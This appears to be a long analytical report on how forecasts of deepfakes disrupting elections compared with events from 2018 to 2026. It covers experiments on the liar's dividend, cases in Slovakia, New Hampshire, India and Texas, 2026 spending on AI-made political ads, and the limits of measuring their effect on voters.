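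People who suspect that a news picture is AI-made may think less of the outlet, even when the picture is real. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. On average, the version people saw made little difference to demand for the outlet's newsletter. But many people believed that the real photograph was AI-made. Demand and the perceived quality of the outlet were about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-made, even when it was authentic. The researchers did not assign this belief at random, so people who disliked the outlet may instead have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

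### Politicians who cry fake

Chesney and Citron predicted that public knowledge of deepfakes would help liars dismiss real evidence. *The Liar's Dividend* reports five experiments on this with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched it instead. One group then saw an invented response in which the politician claimed that nobody could tell what was true any more. A second saw one in which he blamed his opponents and called on supporters to rally round him. A third saw no response.

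Among people who had read about the scandal, both lies raised support for the politician. Claiming that nobody could know what was true raised it by 0.19 standard deviations in February 2021 and 0.24 in November 2022, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the lies. False claims also did better than an apology or silence.

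The lies were much less effective against video. Saying that nobody could know what was true did not help politicians whom people had seen on video in either year. Blaming opponents did not help in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in 2022. The researchers suggest that the results may have changed because more people had heard of deepfakes by then, because the second experiment took place just after the midterms, when partisan feeling was high, or because the participants came from a different survey company.

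These results only partly support Chesney and Citron, who argued that deepfakes would make denials of video and audio believable where they had not been before. The excuse closest to their theory, that anybody can forge anything, failed against video even in 2022, when 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes. False denials worked best against written reports, which a politician could call false long before deepfakes. These denials also did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so one politician's false denial seems to have a narrower effect than the theory's gloomier versions suggest.

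The experiments took place before convincing fakes became easy to make. A video that was enough to discredit the excuse in 2022 might not be enough after fakes have improved for several more years.

### Real recordings that people took for AI

Outside experiments, people do call genuine recordings fake. Ternovski and his colleagues write that in January 2021 some of Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. They also describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making deepfakes that showed her daughter's cheerleading rivals vaping, an accusation the Associated Press reported in March 2021. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had altered the video, and the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". Two months after the arrest became news, prosecutors admitted that they couldn't prove the claim.

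The cheerleading story shows how attribution can spread a false belief. Police did accuse a woman of making deepfakes, and a reporter could confirm that with one phone call. But a reader would naturally have concluded that a parent with no special skills could make a convincing fake to settle a school quarrel, and nobody had checked whether that was true.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, looked for similar mistakes during the 2024 US election. In *Disconnected from reality*, Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright took a random sample of 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the election and mentioned AI. Users misidentified the content in 52% of cases, often by calling authentic material AI-generated. They defended their judgements with faulty versions of the methods online investigators use. ISD's *Platforms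 fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* gives the example of an authentic picture of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally, which some users said her campaign had made with AI.

The 52% figure shows that people who argued about AI in public were often wrong. It doesn't mean that voters were wrong about half the pictures they saw, because ISD sampled only posts that mentioned AI, and people who believe an ordinary photograph rarely post to say so.

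Party loyalty explains some of these errors. In the second experiment by Barari and his colleagues, people sorted real clips from fakes. Half of Republicans believed a real recording of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, but only 20% of Democrats did. Among Republicans, 81% believed a real clip of Trump urging precautions against COVID-19, compared with 58% of Democrats. People in both parties had heard about deepfakes, and they used what they had heard to doubt clips they didn't like.

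In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him talking with other politicians was AI-generated. Investigators found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement, and 91.4% of them distrusted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have made the recording because it contained several overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. Their belief about AI's limits kept them from being deceived, but it was bound to become outdated, and the same argument might have been wrong a few years later.

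Mohamed also studied a real deepfake, a March 2024 recording in which Sudan's army chief seems to order soldiers into civilian homes. Of 106 comments, 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. People more often objected to the man who had shared it, an Israeli broadcaster, or said that his account didn't fit the facts. The most-liked comments are a poor sample of a country at war, because they favour views popular with that account's followers. Still, they suggest that many people judged the broadcaster and the politics before they thought about technology.

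### Separating verification from everything else

None of these experiments isolates the effect of journalists' verification habits on beliefs about AI. That would require comparing the beliefs of people who read a story in which a reporter had checked a claim with those of people who read the same story with the claim only attributed to an expert. The experiments also don't separate the effect of news coverage from the effects of social media or of using the tools. The literature is large, so a study that does these things may exist, but the best-known experiments don't.

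The closest result comes from work on the liar's dividend, which found that a fact-check could remove the support a politician gained by lying. This suggests that a verdict on a claim affects how people judge that claim, but not whether a careful verdict on a suspected deepfake also makes readers believe an unchecked forecast printed beside it.

Researchers could test this with four versions of one news story, each with the same suspicious video and the same expert predicting that deepfakes would disrupt the next election. The reporter would show how the newsroom had checked the video in two versions and only describe the video in the other two. In one version of each pair, the reporter would also tell readers how earlier forecasts had turned out and what would count as this one coming true. A fifth group would read an unrelated story.

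Afterwards, researchers would ask readers how likely they thought the disruption was, how many political videos they thought were fake, how good a deepfake they thought an amateur could make, and how well they expected to spot one. Readers would then try to sort real clips from fakes, because people are poor judges of their own ability. Researchers would also ask which parts of the story readers thought the newsroom had checked. If readers of the verified clip found the forecast more believable and also thought the newspaper had checked the forecast, that would be direct evidence that verifying a clip makes people trust the predictions published with it. If the verified clip made no difference, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the alarming tone or how often people saw the warning.

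Such a study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, as small as the loss of trust among the German readers, the four groups together would need

$$N = \frac{4 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} = 12{,}544$$

people. (The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect.) A big newspaper could manage this. Campante and his colleagues registered a trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers. One group received an article on how to spot deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article, and a third received no email. The planned outcomes were visits to the site and subscriptions, so a survey of beliefs would be the main thing to add.

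The researchers could separate the effect of journalism from that of social media by showing some people the same warning as a post from a stranger. They could measure the effect of the tools by having another group try to make a deepfake. Trying would probably have made people less impressed in 2018, as it did the Poynter journalists who failed, but it could make them more impressed in 2026.

A new experiment can't show what the coverage did between 2017 and 2020, because almost everyone has since heard of deepfakes. Old surveys might still help if any pollster was asking about fake videos in the week of 13 June 2019. Researchers could then compare people interviewed before the House hearing with those interviewed after it. News stories surged that week while the software barely changed, so a sudden rise in belief would point to the publicity. But the fake Zuckerberg video was spreading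 in the same week, and it would be hard to tell readers alarmed by the hearing from those who had just watched the clip.

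## Did the predictions come true between 2023 and 2026?

Several forecasts from 2018 and 2019 had no deadline, so the lack of a major deepfake in the 2020 election didn't disprove them. Chesney and Citron, for example, had written only that a well-made and well-timed fake would tip an election "sooner or later". The closest case up to then came in Slovakia in September 2023.

### A recording in Slovakia

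Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording began to spread on Facebook. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the conversation had never taken place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that the recording was AI-generated.

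The timing left little chance to reply, because politicians and the media in Slovakia are supposed to stay silent about the campaign for the 48 hours before the polls open. Facebook's rule of January 2020 covered only video, and Wired pointed out after the vote that it therefore didn't apply to the fake, which was an audio recording.

Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18.0% of the vote, behind former prime minister Robert Fico's party, Smer, with 22.9%. Some news outlets asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung. The result looked suspicious because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia first. But exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so their results would have reflected any votes the recording changed. The mismatch is therefore better evidence of polling error than of the recording's influence.

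Smer finished nearly 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To account for that margin, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep twice as many of Šimečka's supporters at home. That isn't impossible in a country of more than five million people, but nobody measured how many voters heard the recording in time, let alone believed it. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that foreign coverage overstated the recording's role, and they point to older weaknesses in Slovak politics, such as low trust in institutions, sympathy for Russia, and politicians who spread false stories themselves. They make a good case that the result can be explained without the recording, but they can't show that it had no effect.

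### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state answered phone calls in which a voice like President Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that a street magician from New Orleans made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Lee's face swap in 2019 took two weeks and $552, so the argument that deepfakes took too much time and money to make no longer held, at least for voices.

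Voters reported the call at once, and the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Biden won the primary comfortably on write-in votes, as his name wasn't on the ballot. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had hired the magician, had worked for one of Biden's rivals, but he said he had acted alone to show how dangerous the technology was. If that's true, he was doing much the same as Future Advocacy and RepresentUs had done in 2019 and 2020, except that he didn't tell his audience the call was fake.

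American officials reacted quickly. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls on 8 February. Tuquero reports that Kramer faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025. Tuquero adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it that year. The penalties may have deterred imitators, or few people may have wanted to try.

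### Indonesia and India

In other countries, parties openly used deepfakes to promote themselves. In January 2024, a politician from Golkar, a large Indonesian party, posted a deepfake of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, urging people to vote. It had more than 4.7 million views on X, according to CNN. Golkar backed Prabowo Subianto, a former general who was once Suharto's son-in-law, for president. Prabowo had a bad reputation on human rights, and his campaign softened his image with a chubby cartoon of him made with an AI image generator. He won with about 58% of the vote. A fake recording of a party leader scolding Prabowo's rival Anies Baswedan also circulated, but it got much less attention abroad.

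India voted from April to June 2024. Wired reported that political campaigns had made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting started, so a voter might hear a local politician greet them by name. A party in Tamil Nadu had made deepfake video of its late leader, M. Karunanidhi, speaking. Indians also saw unauthorised fakes, such as clips of the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and both actors complained to the police. But one of the campaign's best-known scandals involved a cheapfake, a real speech by the home minister, Amit Shah, that somebody had edited so that he seemed to promise an end to quotas for disadvantaged castes.

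The BJP had already done something like this in Delhi in 2020, when its videos showed Manoj Tiwari speaking a dialect he hadn't recorded. By 2024 it was happening on a larger scale. The forecasters of 2018 had thought much more about enemies making deepfakes of a candidate than about candidates making deepfakes of themselves.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

By one common estimate, about half of the world's people lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. Researchers tried several ways of counting the AI used in those elections, but each method misses something.

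A team led by Sam Stockwell at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024. They compared the results with polling expectations and saw no clear sign that the interference had made a difference. In a second study, they found 16 viral fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

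The comparison with polls would catch a fake that moved the vote by ten points but not one that moved it by one point, because polls are often wrong by two or three points for ordinary reasons. Researchers can only count viral fakes that come to public attention, as the Delhi videos showed.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use that Wired had collected from elections around the world. For each case, they asked whether the maker intended to deceive anybody and what it would have cost to make something equally misleading without AI. They judged that 39 weren't meant to deceive, such as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. For the rest, they usually concluded that a forger could have hired an impressionist or an actor, or edited a photograph. The question about cost is more useful because it tests whether the technology added anything. But the answers depend on their judgement,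 and even if one fake would cost the same without AI, a thousand might not. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, whose collection of false claims about the US election contained about seven times as many cheapfakes as AI-made items.

Researchers at Purdue University kept a third list, of political deepfakes in the United States. Tuquero reports that the most common purpose was satire, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment.

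### How reporters judged 2024

Reporters mostly concluded that the warnings had been wrong. Tuquero wrote in PolitiFact in December 2024 that the expected avalanche "never materialized". Her sources include a Time article on AI's "underwhelming impact" and a Conversation article titled "The apocalypse that wasn't". She also quotes Meta's own report on that year's elections, in which AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation.

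Tuquero's article is more useful than a headline because it describes how else voters were misled. Donald Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches and interviews, without a forged video, that Democrats were bringing in immigrants to vote illegally. Russian operatives hired an actor for a staged video in which a woman accuses Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. US intelligence officials said in September that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. Siwei Lyu, who in 2019 had expected the real danger to come with better tools, told Tuquero that people had other ways to gain influence.

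She also found politicians trying to benefit from the liar's dividend. Trump claimed that a montage of his gaffes and a real photograph of a Harris crowd were AI-generated. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had posted offensive comments on a pornography forum, Robinson blamed AI. An expert called that explanation "nearly impossible", and Robinson lost the election badly.

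Daniel Schiff of Purdue, one of the researchers behind *The Liar's Dividend*, gave some of the credit to the precautions: laws in 16 states, rules at technology companies and public awareness. Meneses made the same argument about 2020, and it has the same weakness here. OpenAI and Meta did provide some direct evidence this time, saying their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and people with worse intentions could use other software.

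After the American vote, the hidden campaign and the last-minute fake both appeared in European elections, but separately. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a covert TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The campaign relied on coordinated accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video imitating the national broadcaster's news showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Her campaign denied it, Meta took it down, and she won with about 63% of the vote.

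### The money in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, reporters who had called 2024 "not the AI election" saw a very different campaign. Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted that Congress still hadn't regulated AI in politics. The examples in Axios's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) included defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

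The figures that nearly everybody quoted come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks political advertising and published running totals all year. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes its method. Staff followed news reports about AI-made ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for AI visuals in the material they were already tracking. They then added up estimates of what each sponsor had paid to show the ads on television, streaming services or the web.

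| | 28 May | 4 September | 11 October | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements found | 33 | 164 | 220 | No figure |
| Spending | $19.7 million | Just under $80 million | $137 million | $187 million |
| Republican share of advertisements | No figure | 80% | 81% | See below |
| Republican share of spending | No figure | 83% | 88% | See below |
| Advertisements without a disclaimer | No figure | 69% | 73% | No figure |

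The October figures are from Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The same researchers found less than $50,000 in such spending during the entire 2024 campaign.

The final figure of $187 million has a weaker source. It comes from a two-sentence item in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which took it from an article by Tuquero for Poynter. Deck also wrote that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is hard to reconcile with the October count, when about 178 of the 220 advertisements were Republican. To reach 90%, Republicans would have had to release nearly 200 more in three weeks while nobody else released any. The 90% is more likely the Republican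 share of spending, which had already reached 88%.

All of these totals are too low, as the researchers say, because a sponsor can use AI without anyone noticing. The true share of AI-made advertisements with disclaimers is probably below 27%, because labelled ones can be found by searching for the disclaimer, while unlabelled ones have to be noticed. Greenwood counts 30 states that require disclaimers in some form.

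The $187 million also covers more than deepfakes. The researchers counted any advertisement "generated or enhanced" with AI, and as Rogelberg points out, AI may supply anything from a candidate's likeness to a replacement for stock footage. Nearly all of the money paid for showing the advertisements to people, not for making them. Lee Foster had called reaching an audience the propagandist's real difficulty, and American campaigns solved it in the usual way, by buying advertising time.

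The sum was still a small part of campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) puts advertising for Congress and governorships at just under $2 billion by late May, so AI-made advertisements were about 1% of it. Total spending on AI-made advertisements rose by about $57 million between early September and 11 October. In almost the same weeks, advertisers spent around $960 million on Senate races. Even if all the new AI-made advertising had been for Senate races, it would have made up about 6% of that spending.

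#### Why mostly Republicans?

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, thinks Republican voters are more likely to accept AI in a campaign because Trump and other leaders have championed the industry. Isabel Linzer, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said that the administration's use of AI images had made them normal. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Democratic operatives as worried about privacy and their jobs. Consultants in the two parties also differed somewhat on ethics. FiftyPlusOne reports that 68% of Republican consultants and 56% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole advertisement with AI if its use was disclosed. Without disclosure, the figures were 20% and 11%.

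Both parties used the technology in the Texas primaries, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). In the most talked-about example, Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, posted a video of his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the video had a disclaimer at the end and that the dancers' unnatural movements showed it was fake anyway.

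### James Talarico

Paxton won the nomination, and his Democratic opponent in November was James Talarico, a state legislator who often talks about his Christian faith. Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

In March, the Republicans' national Senate campaign committee released an advertisement in which a lifelike Talarico reads out old posts from his X account, which he wrote but never read aloud on camera. A conservative group called Citizens for Sanity went further in June with six advertisements. In one, Talarico wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that the group spent a six-figure sum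 on the campaign. Tuquero found about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook (the number of times an advertisement appeared on a screen) and reports that people had watched the singing advertisement millions of times online.

She then fact-checked these advertisements, as PolitiFact had done with the Pelosi video. Nobody needed to ask whether they were real, so she checked what they implied. In the fake, Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence for a group of armed men. The real Talarico had said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", and his critics had been leaving out the lock for months. Leaving out part of a quotation doesn't require AI, and the Trump campaign did it in 2020 with Biden's sentence about safety. The song implied that Talarico wanted to change children's gender, but he had said on 8 June that he opposed gender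 reassignment surgery for minors.

By October Paxton had his own advertisement, in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico told reporters that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race", and he responded with advertisements too. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes one in which he walks through a warehouse full of televisions showing the attack advertisements and denies belonging to the Chinese Communist Party. Another ended with the line "Made by humans, not AI."

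The Texas deepfake law didn't apply to the June advertisements because its 30-day pre-election window didn't open until 4 October. The law also requires an intent to deceive, and Citizens for Sanity could have argued that it didn't intend viewers to believe the dress was real. A bill to require labels had stalled in the legislature, The Texas Tribune reported.

Most of the money spent on Paxton's side was not his own. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that he bought almost no advertising himself in September, when outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising in the race. Talarico won on 3 November, although only 27% of the $96 million spent in Texas in the two weeks to 11 October had favoured him (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

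### Did the advertisements sway voters?

Later that month, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI, after heavy losses "up and down the ballot". The title states as fact that the ads didn't sway voters, which election results can't show.

Talarico's victory doesn't show what effect the advertisements had. They may have done nothing, reduced his margin, or helped him by making Paxton look dishonest, as the Democrats in Shuham's article were betting they would. The national results don't help much either. Republicans bought most of the AI-made advertisements and had a bad year, but a party can have a bad year for many reasons, so comparing the campaigns that used AI with those that didn't mostly compares the two parties.

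A candidate's defeat after a deepfake attack doesn't show that the deepfake caused it. In May, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky lost a Republican primary to Ed Gallrein by ten points after deepfake advertisements had attacked him. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that one of them "in part, did its job", but called a direct link between the advertisement and the loss debatable. Trump had backed Gallrein and attacked Massie for months, which seems enough to explain the result. Louisville Public Media had also reported that deepfake advertisements were attacking both men, so one target was bound to win and the other to lose, whatever effect the advertisements had.

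#### What experiments can tell us

Ordinary campaign advertising gives a sensible starting guess. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising*, put together 59 experiments in which about 34,000 Americans saw real campaign advertisements or something unrelated, chosen at random. On average an advertisement moved people's intended vote by 0.7 of a percentage point, which is too little to tell apart from nothing. Anybody who wanted to detect an effect that small in a simple comparison of two groups, in a close race, would need

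$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.007^2} = 80{,}000$$

people in each group. (The 0.25 reflects a vote split about evenly.) Researchers can bring the number down by asking people about their politics beforehand, but it gives an idea of how little one Senate race can reveal.

An advertisement with a deepfake might work better than an ordinary one, but earlier experiments suggest that any advantage would not be large. Barari and his colleagues found that a fake video of a scandal deceived no more people than the same story in text. However, they tested deception, and the advertisements against Talarico mostly weren't trying to deceive anyone about whether he had worn the dress, but worked more like cartoons. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognise such an advertisement as AI may still absorb its false claims, which is plausible but untested for these advertisements.

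Strategists were more confident, and in March The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters story in which political strategists and experts said the advertisements appeared to be effective. A 2025 study in the Journal of Creative Communications supported them, finding that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. The study is evidence that deepfakes can mislead, but it doesn't show whether they work better than conventional attacks. Strategists who sell advertising have a reason to think they do.

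#### Backfire

Some research suggests that voters punish the sponsor of an ad labeled as AI. In an experiment with invented candidates at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, an AI label lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had made the ad. In a later experiment for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), researchers put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that voters distrusted a video significantly more when it had the disclaimer. Ternovski and his colleagues had found much the same with their general warning about deepfakes, so the evidence is becoming fairly solid that a notice about AI lowers belief in whatever people see next to it.

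If labels hurt the sponsor, campaigns have good reason to leave them off, which may partly explain why about three-quarters of the advertisements in the Wesleyan count had none. The experiments' results may therefore apply poorly to the typical AI-made advertisement of 2026, since viewers of an unlabelled one had to notice the use of AI for themselves.

In the AAPC Foundation's survey in October, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected even to a campaign using AI to copy its own candidate's voice. Majorities that large must include most Republicans. But people also tend to say they dislike negative advertising, and campaigns keep paying for it. A voter can disapprove of the crayon and the Bible and still come away thinking Talarico is odd about religion.

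An ordinary trial would settle whether deepfakes sway voters more than other forms of the same attack. Researchers would make three versions of one attack on a candidate, using a deepfake of him, an actor or a cartoon, and plain text on a screen. They would show each version to a random group and ask a few weeks later how they meant to vote. Some party consultants have probably run tests like this, since campaigns routinely test advertisements on panels, but they rarely publish them.

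### The forecasts beside the events

Forecasters in 2018 and 2019 mostly imagined that a hidden enemy, often a foreign state, would release a convincing video too late for anyone to answer it.

| Case | Who made it | Open or secret | When | How it spread | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The typical forecast | A hostile state or a hidden enemy | Secret | The eve of the vote | A viral video | Changes the result |
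| Slovakia, 2023 | Unknown | Secret | Two days before | A recording on social media | Disputed, never measured |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | A consultant and a magician | Secret at first | Two days before | Phone calls | Never measured; the target won |
| Indonesia, 2024 | Golkar | Open | Over five weeks before | Social media | Never measured |
| India, 2024 | Mostly parties and candidates | Mostly open | Throughout | Phone calls and messages | Never measured |
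| Ireland, 2025 | Unknown | Secret | Days before | Social media | Never measured; the target won |
| Texas, 2026 | A party committee, an outside group and Paxton | Open about the sponsor, not always about AI | March to November | Paid advertising | Never measured; the target won |

Slovakia is the closest match to the predictions, although the fake there was an audio recording. Chesney and Citron deserve some credit because their 2018 example was an audio clip, while most journalists and politicians who took up the idea described a video. The forecasters were right about the timing in three of the six cases. They were least accurate about who would make the fakes. The makers in two cases are unknown and could have been foreign agents, but in the other four they were local, and three of those were parties or their allies.

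Hwang argued in 2018 that propagandists are pragmatists who want cheap results. By 2026 the tools had become cheap and pragmatic people had started using them, so his reasoning held up better than his optimistic conclusion. In 2020, politicians could excuse crude fakes as jokes, but that excuse seemed unavailable for a realistic deepfake. Citizens for Sanity got around this by putting a realistic version of Talarico's face in an absurd scene. Viewers could recognize him, and the group could still say the scene wasn't meant literally.

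An old bet over cocktails was about whether a deepfake of a candidate would pass two million views before anyone debunked it. By June 2026, the deepfake of Talarico singing had been viewed millions of times. Whether it would have won the bet depends on what "debunked" means for a video whose makers weren't really hiding that it was fake, which the terms didn't address.

The visible fakes may not have been the most important use of AI in the campaign. Axios reported that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate how voters would react to events and to track opinion on social media, and that they expected AI agents to start calling voters. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting data but later turned out to have relied on it heavily, and warns that the most effective uses of AI in 2026 may not become known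 until 2027 or later.

Ridout worried that candidates would spend time fighting misinformation that they could have spent explaining their plans. This effect was visible in Texas without an experiment. Talarico, who had much less money behind him than Paxton, paid for an advertisement telling Texans that he wasn't a Chinese communist.

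## What does the record teach about forecasting the social harms of AI?

Forecasters in 2018 and 2019 predicted the tools better than they predicted what people would do with them or how others would respond. They expected fakes to become cheap and convincing, and that happened. Many also expected enemies to disrupt elections with them, but nobody has shown that this happened. "Deepfakes will disrupt the election" combines a claim about tools with a claim about people, and being right about the tools is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the people.

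### From ability to harm

Deepfake technology harms an election only if several conditions are all met. Someone must be able to make a convincing fake, and a person with a stake in the race must be able to get the tools. That person must choose a deepfake over an easier trick and release it. Voters must see it in time, believe it and act differently because of it.

The table gives each condition a probability for one close US Senate race. All the figures are illustrative, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

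| Condition | What has to happen | Expensive tools | Cheap tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Someone can make a convincing fake of the candidate | 95% | 95% |
| Access | A person with a stake in the race can get the tools | 60% | 99% |
| Motive | That person prefers a deepfake to an easier trick | 80% | 80% |
| Use | They release it | 50% | 50% |
| Reach | Many voters see it before voting | 50% | 50% |
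| Belief | Most of those voters believe it | 70% | 70% |
| Changed behaviour | Enough of them change their vote to change the winner | 5% | 5% |
| All seven | | 0.40% | 0.66% |

With expensive tools the calculation is

$$0.95 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.05 \approx 0.004$$

or one race in 250. Six of the seven conditions are at least as likely as not, and those six together come to 8%. So a deepfake that many voters see and believe is 20 times as likely here as one that decides the race, though a headline about "disruption" could mean either.

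Making the tools cheap raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.66%. Access can't exceed 100%, so improving it alone can't double the total, whereas raising the last figure from 5% to 10% would. Much of the coverage from 2018 to 2020 was about how easy the tools were becoming, which was real news but concerned a step that could add little to the total.

The low cost of making deepfakes matters more when people can try them in many races. If 30 independent races each had a 0.40% chance of being decided by a deepfake, the chance that at least one would be is about 11%, and at 0.66% it would be about 18%. Someone who doubts that a deepfake will decide a particular race may therefore agree with someone who expects one to decide a race somewhere. The cocktail wager of 2018 covered campaigns anywhere in the world, according to Political Wire (2018), while Metaculus asked only about national candidates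 in the United States. A "yes" was therefore more likely on the wager, so the crowd's advantage over the bettors is smaller than it looks.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make likely events look nearly impossible. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably a strong one, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%. Deepfakes raise the same problem, since a fake that reaches millions of people has often spread because people believe it. A forecaster can also lower any estimate by adding more steps, so a separate estimate based on how often such events have happened is a useful check.

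The chain also covers only one route to the harm. The invented story about immigrants eating pets spread widely before the 2024 election, and PolitiFact found that AI did not drive it.

Researchers have begun to measure some of the steps. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw them, 73 wrote at least two messages. In the researchers' survey experiment, a persuasive conversation had won over about five people in 100 a month later. At those rates, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

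Chen and colleagues put the cost of a vote at $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary video advertising, but the comparison depends on how much of a survey effect they assumed would survive in a real campaign. Twelve experts had given estimates from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They applied the 1% to the advertisements and no discount to the chatbots, an imbalance they acknowledge. If they had used the median for the advertisements, one that costs 5 cents to show would win a vote for about $7, far less than a chatbot.

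### Forecasts that can fail

Small differences in a forecasting question's resolution criteria can change the estimate a lot. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten complained about a question on whether an AI song would reach the top 20. His estimates ranged from about 80% to 5%, depending on what counted as an AI song (for example, whether humans could edit the words and sing it).

In September 2024, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, put the chance of a major deepfake scandal in the US presidential campaign at 26%. The market, *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, required a deepfake that was apparently made to influence the election, reached at least 100,000 voters, and was still believed by many people after a conclusive debunking, as reported by mainstream news media.

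The fake Biden robocall doesn't qualify, since one commenter on the market cited an estimate that it reached at most 25,000 voters. A better candidate is a spoof advertisement that cloned Kamala Harris's voice, which Elon Musk reposted without its creator's "parody" label. But Indicator, a publication about online deception, doubted that anyone believed Harris had called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet". Based on these cases, the sensible answer is "No", though "many people" is open to argument because no number is specified.

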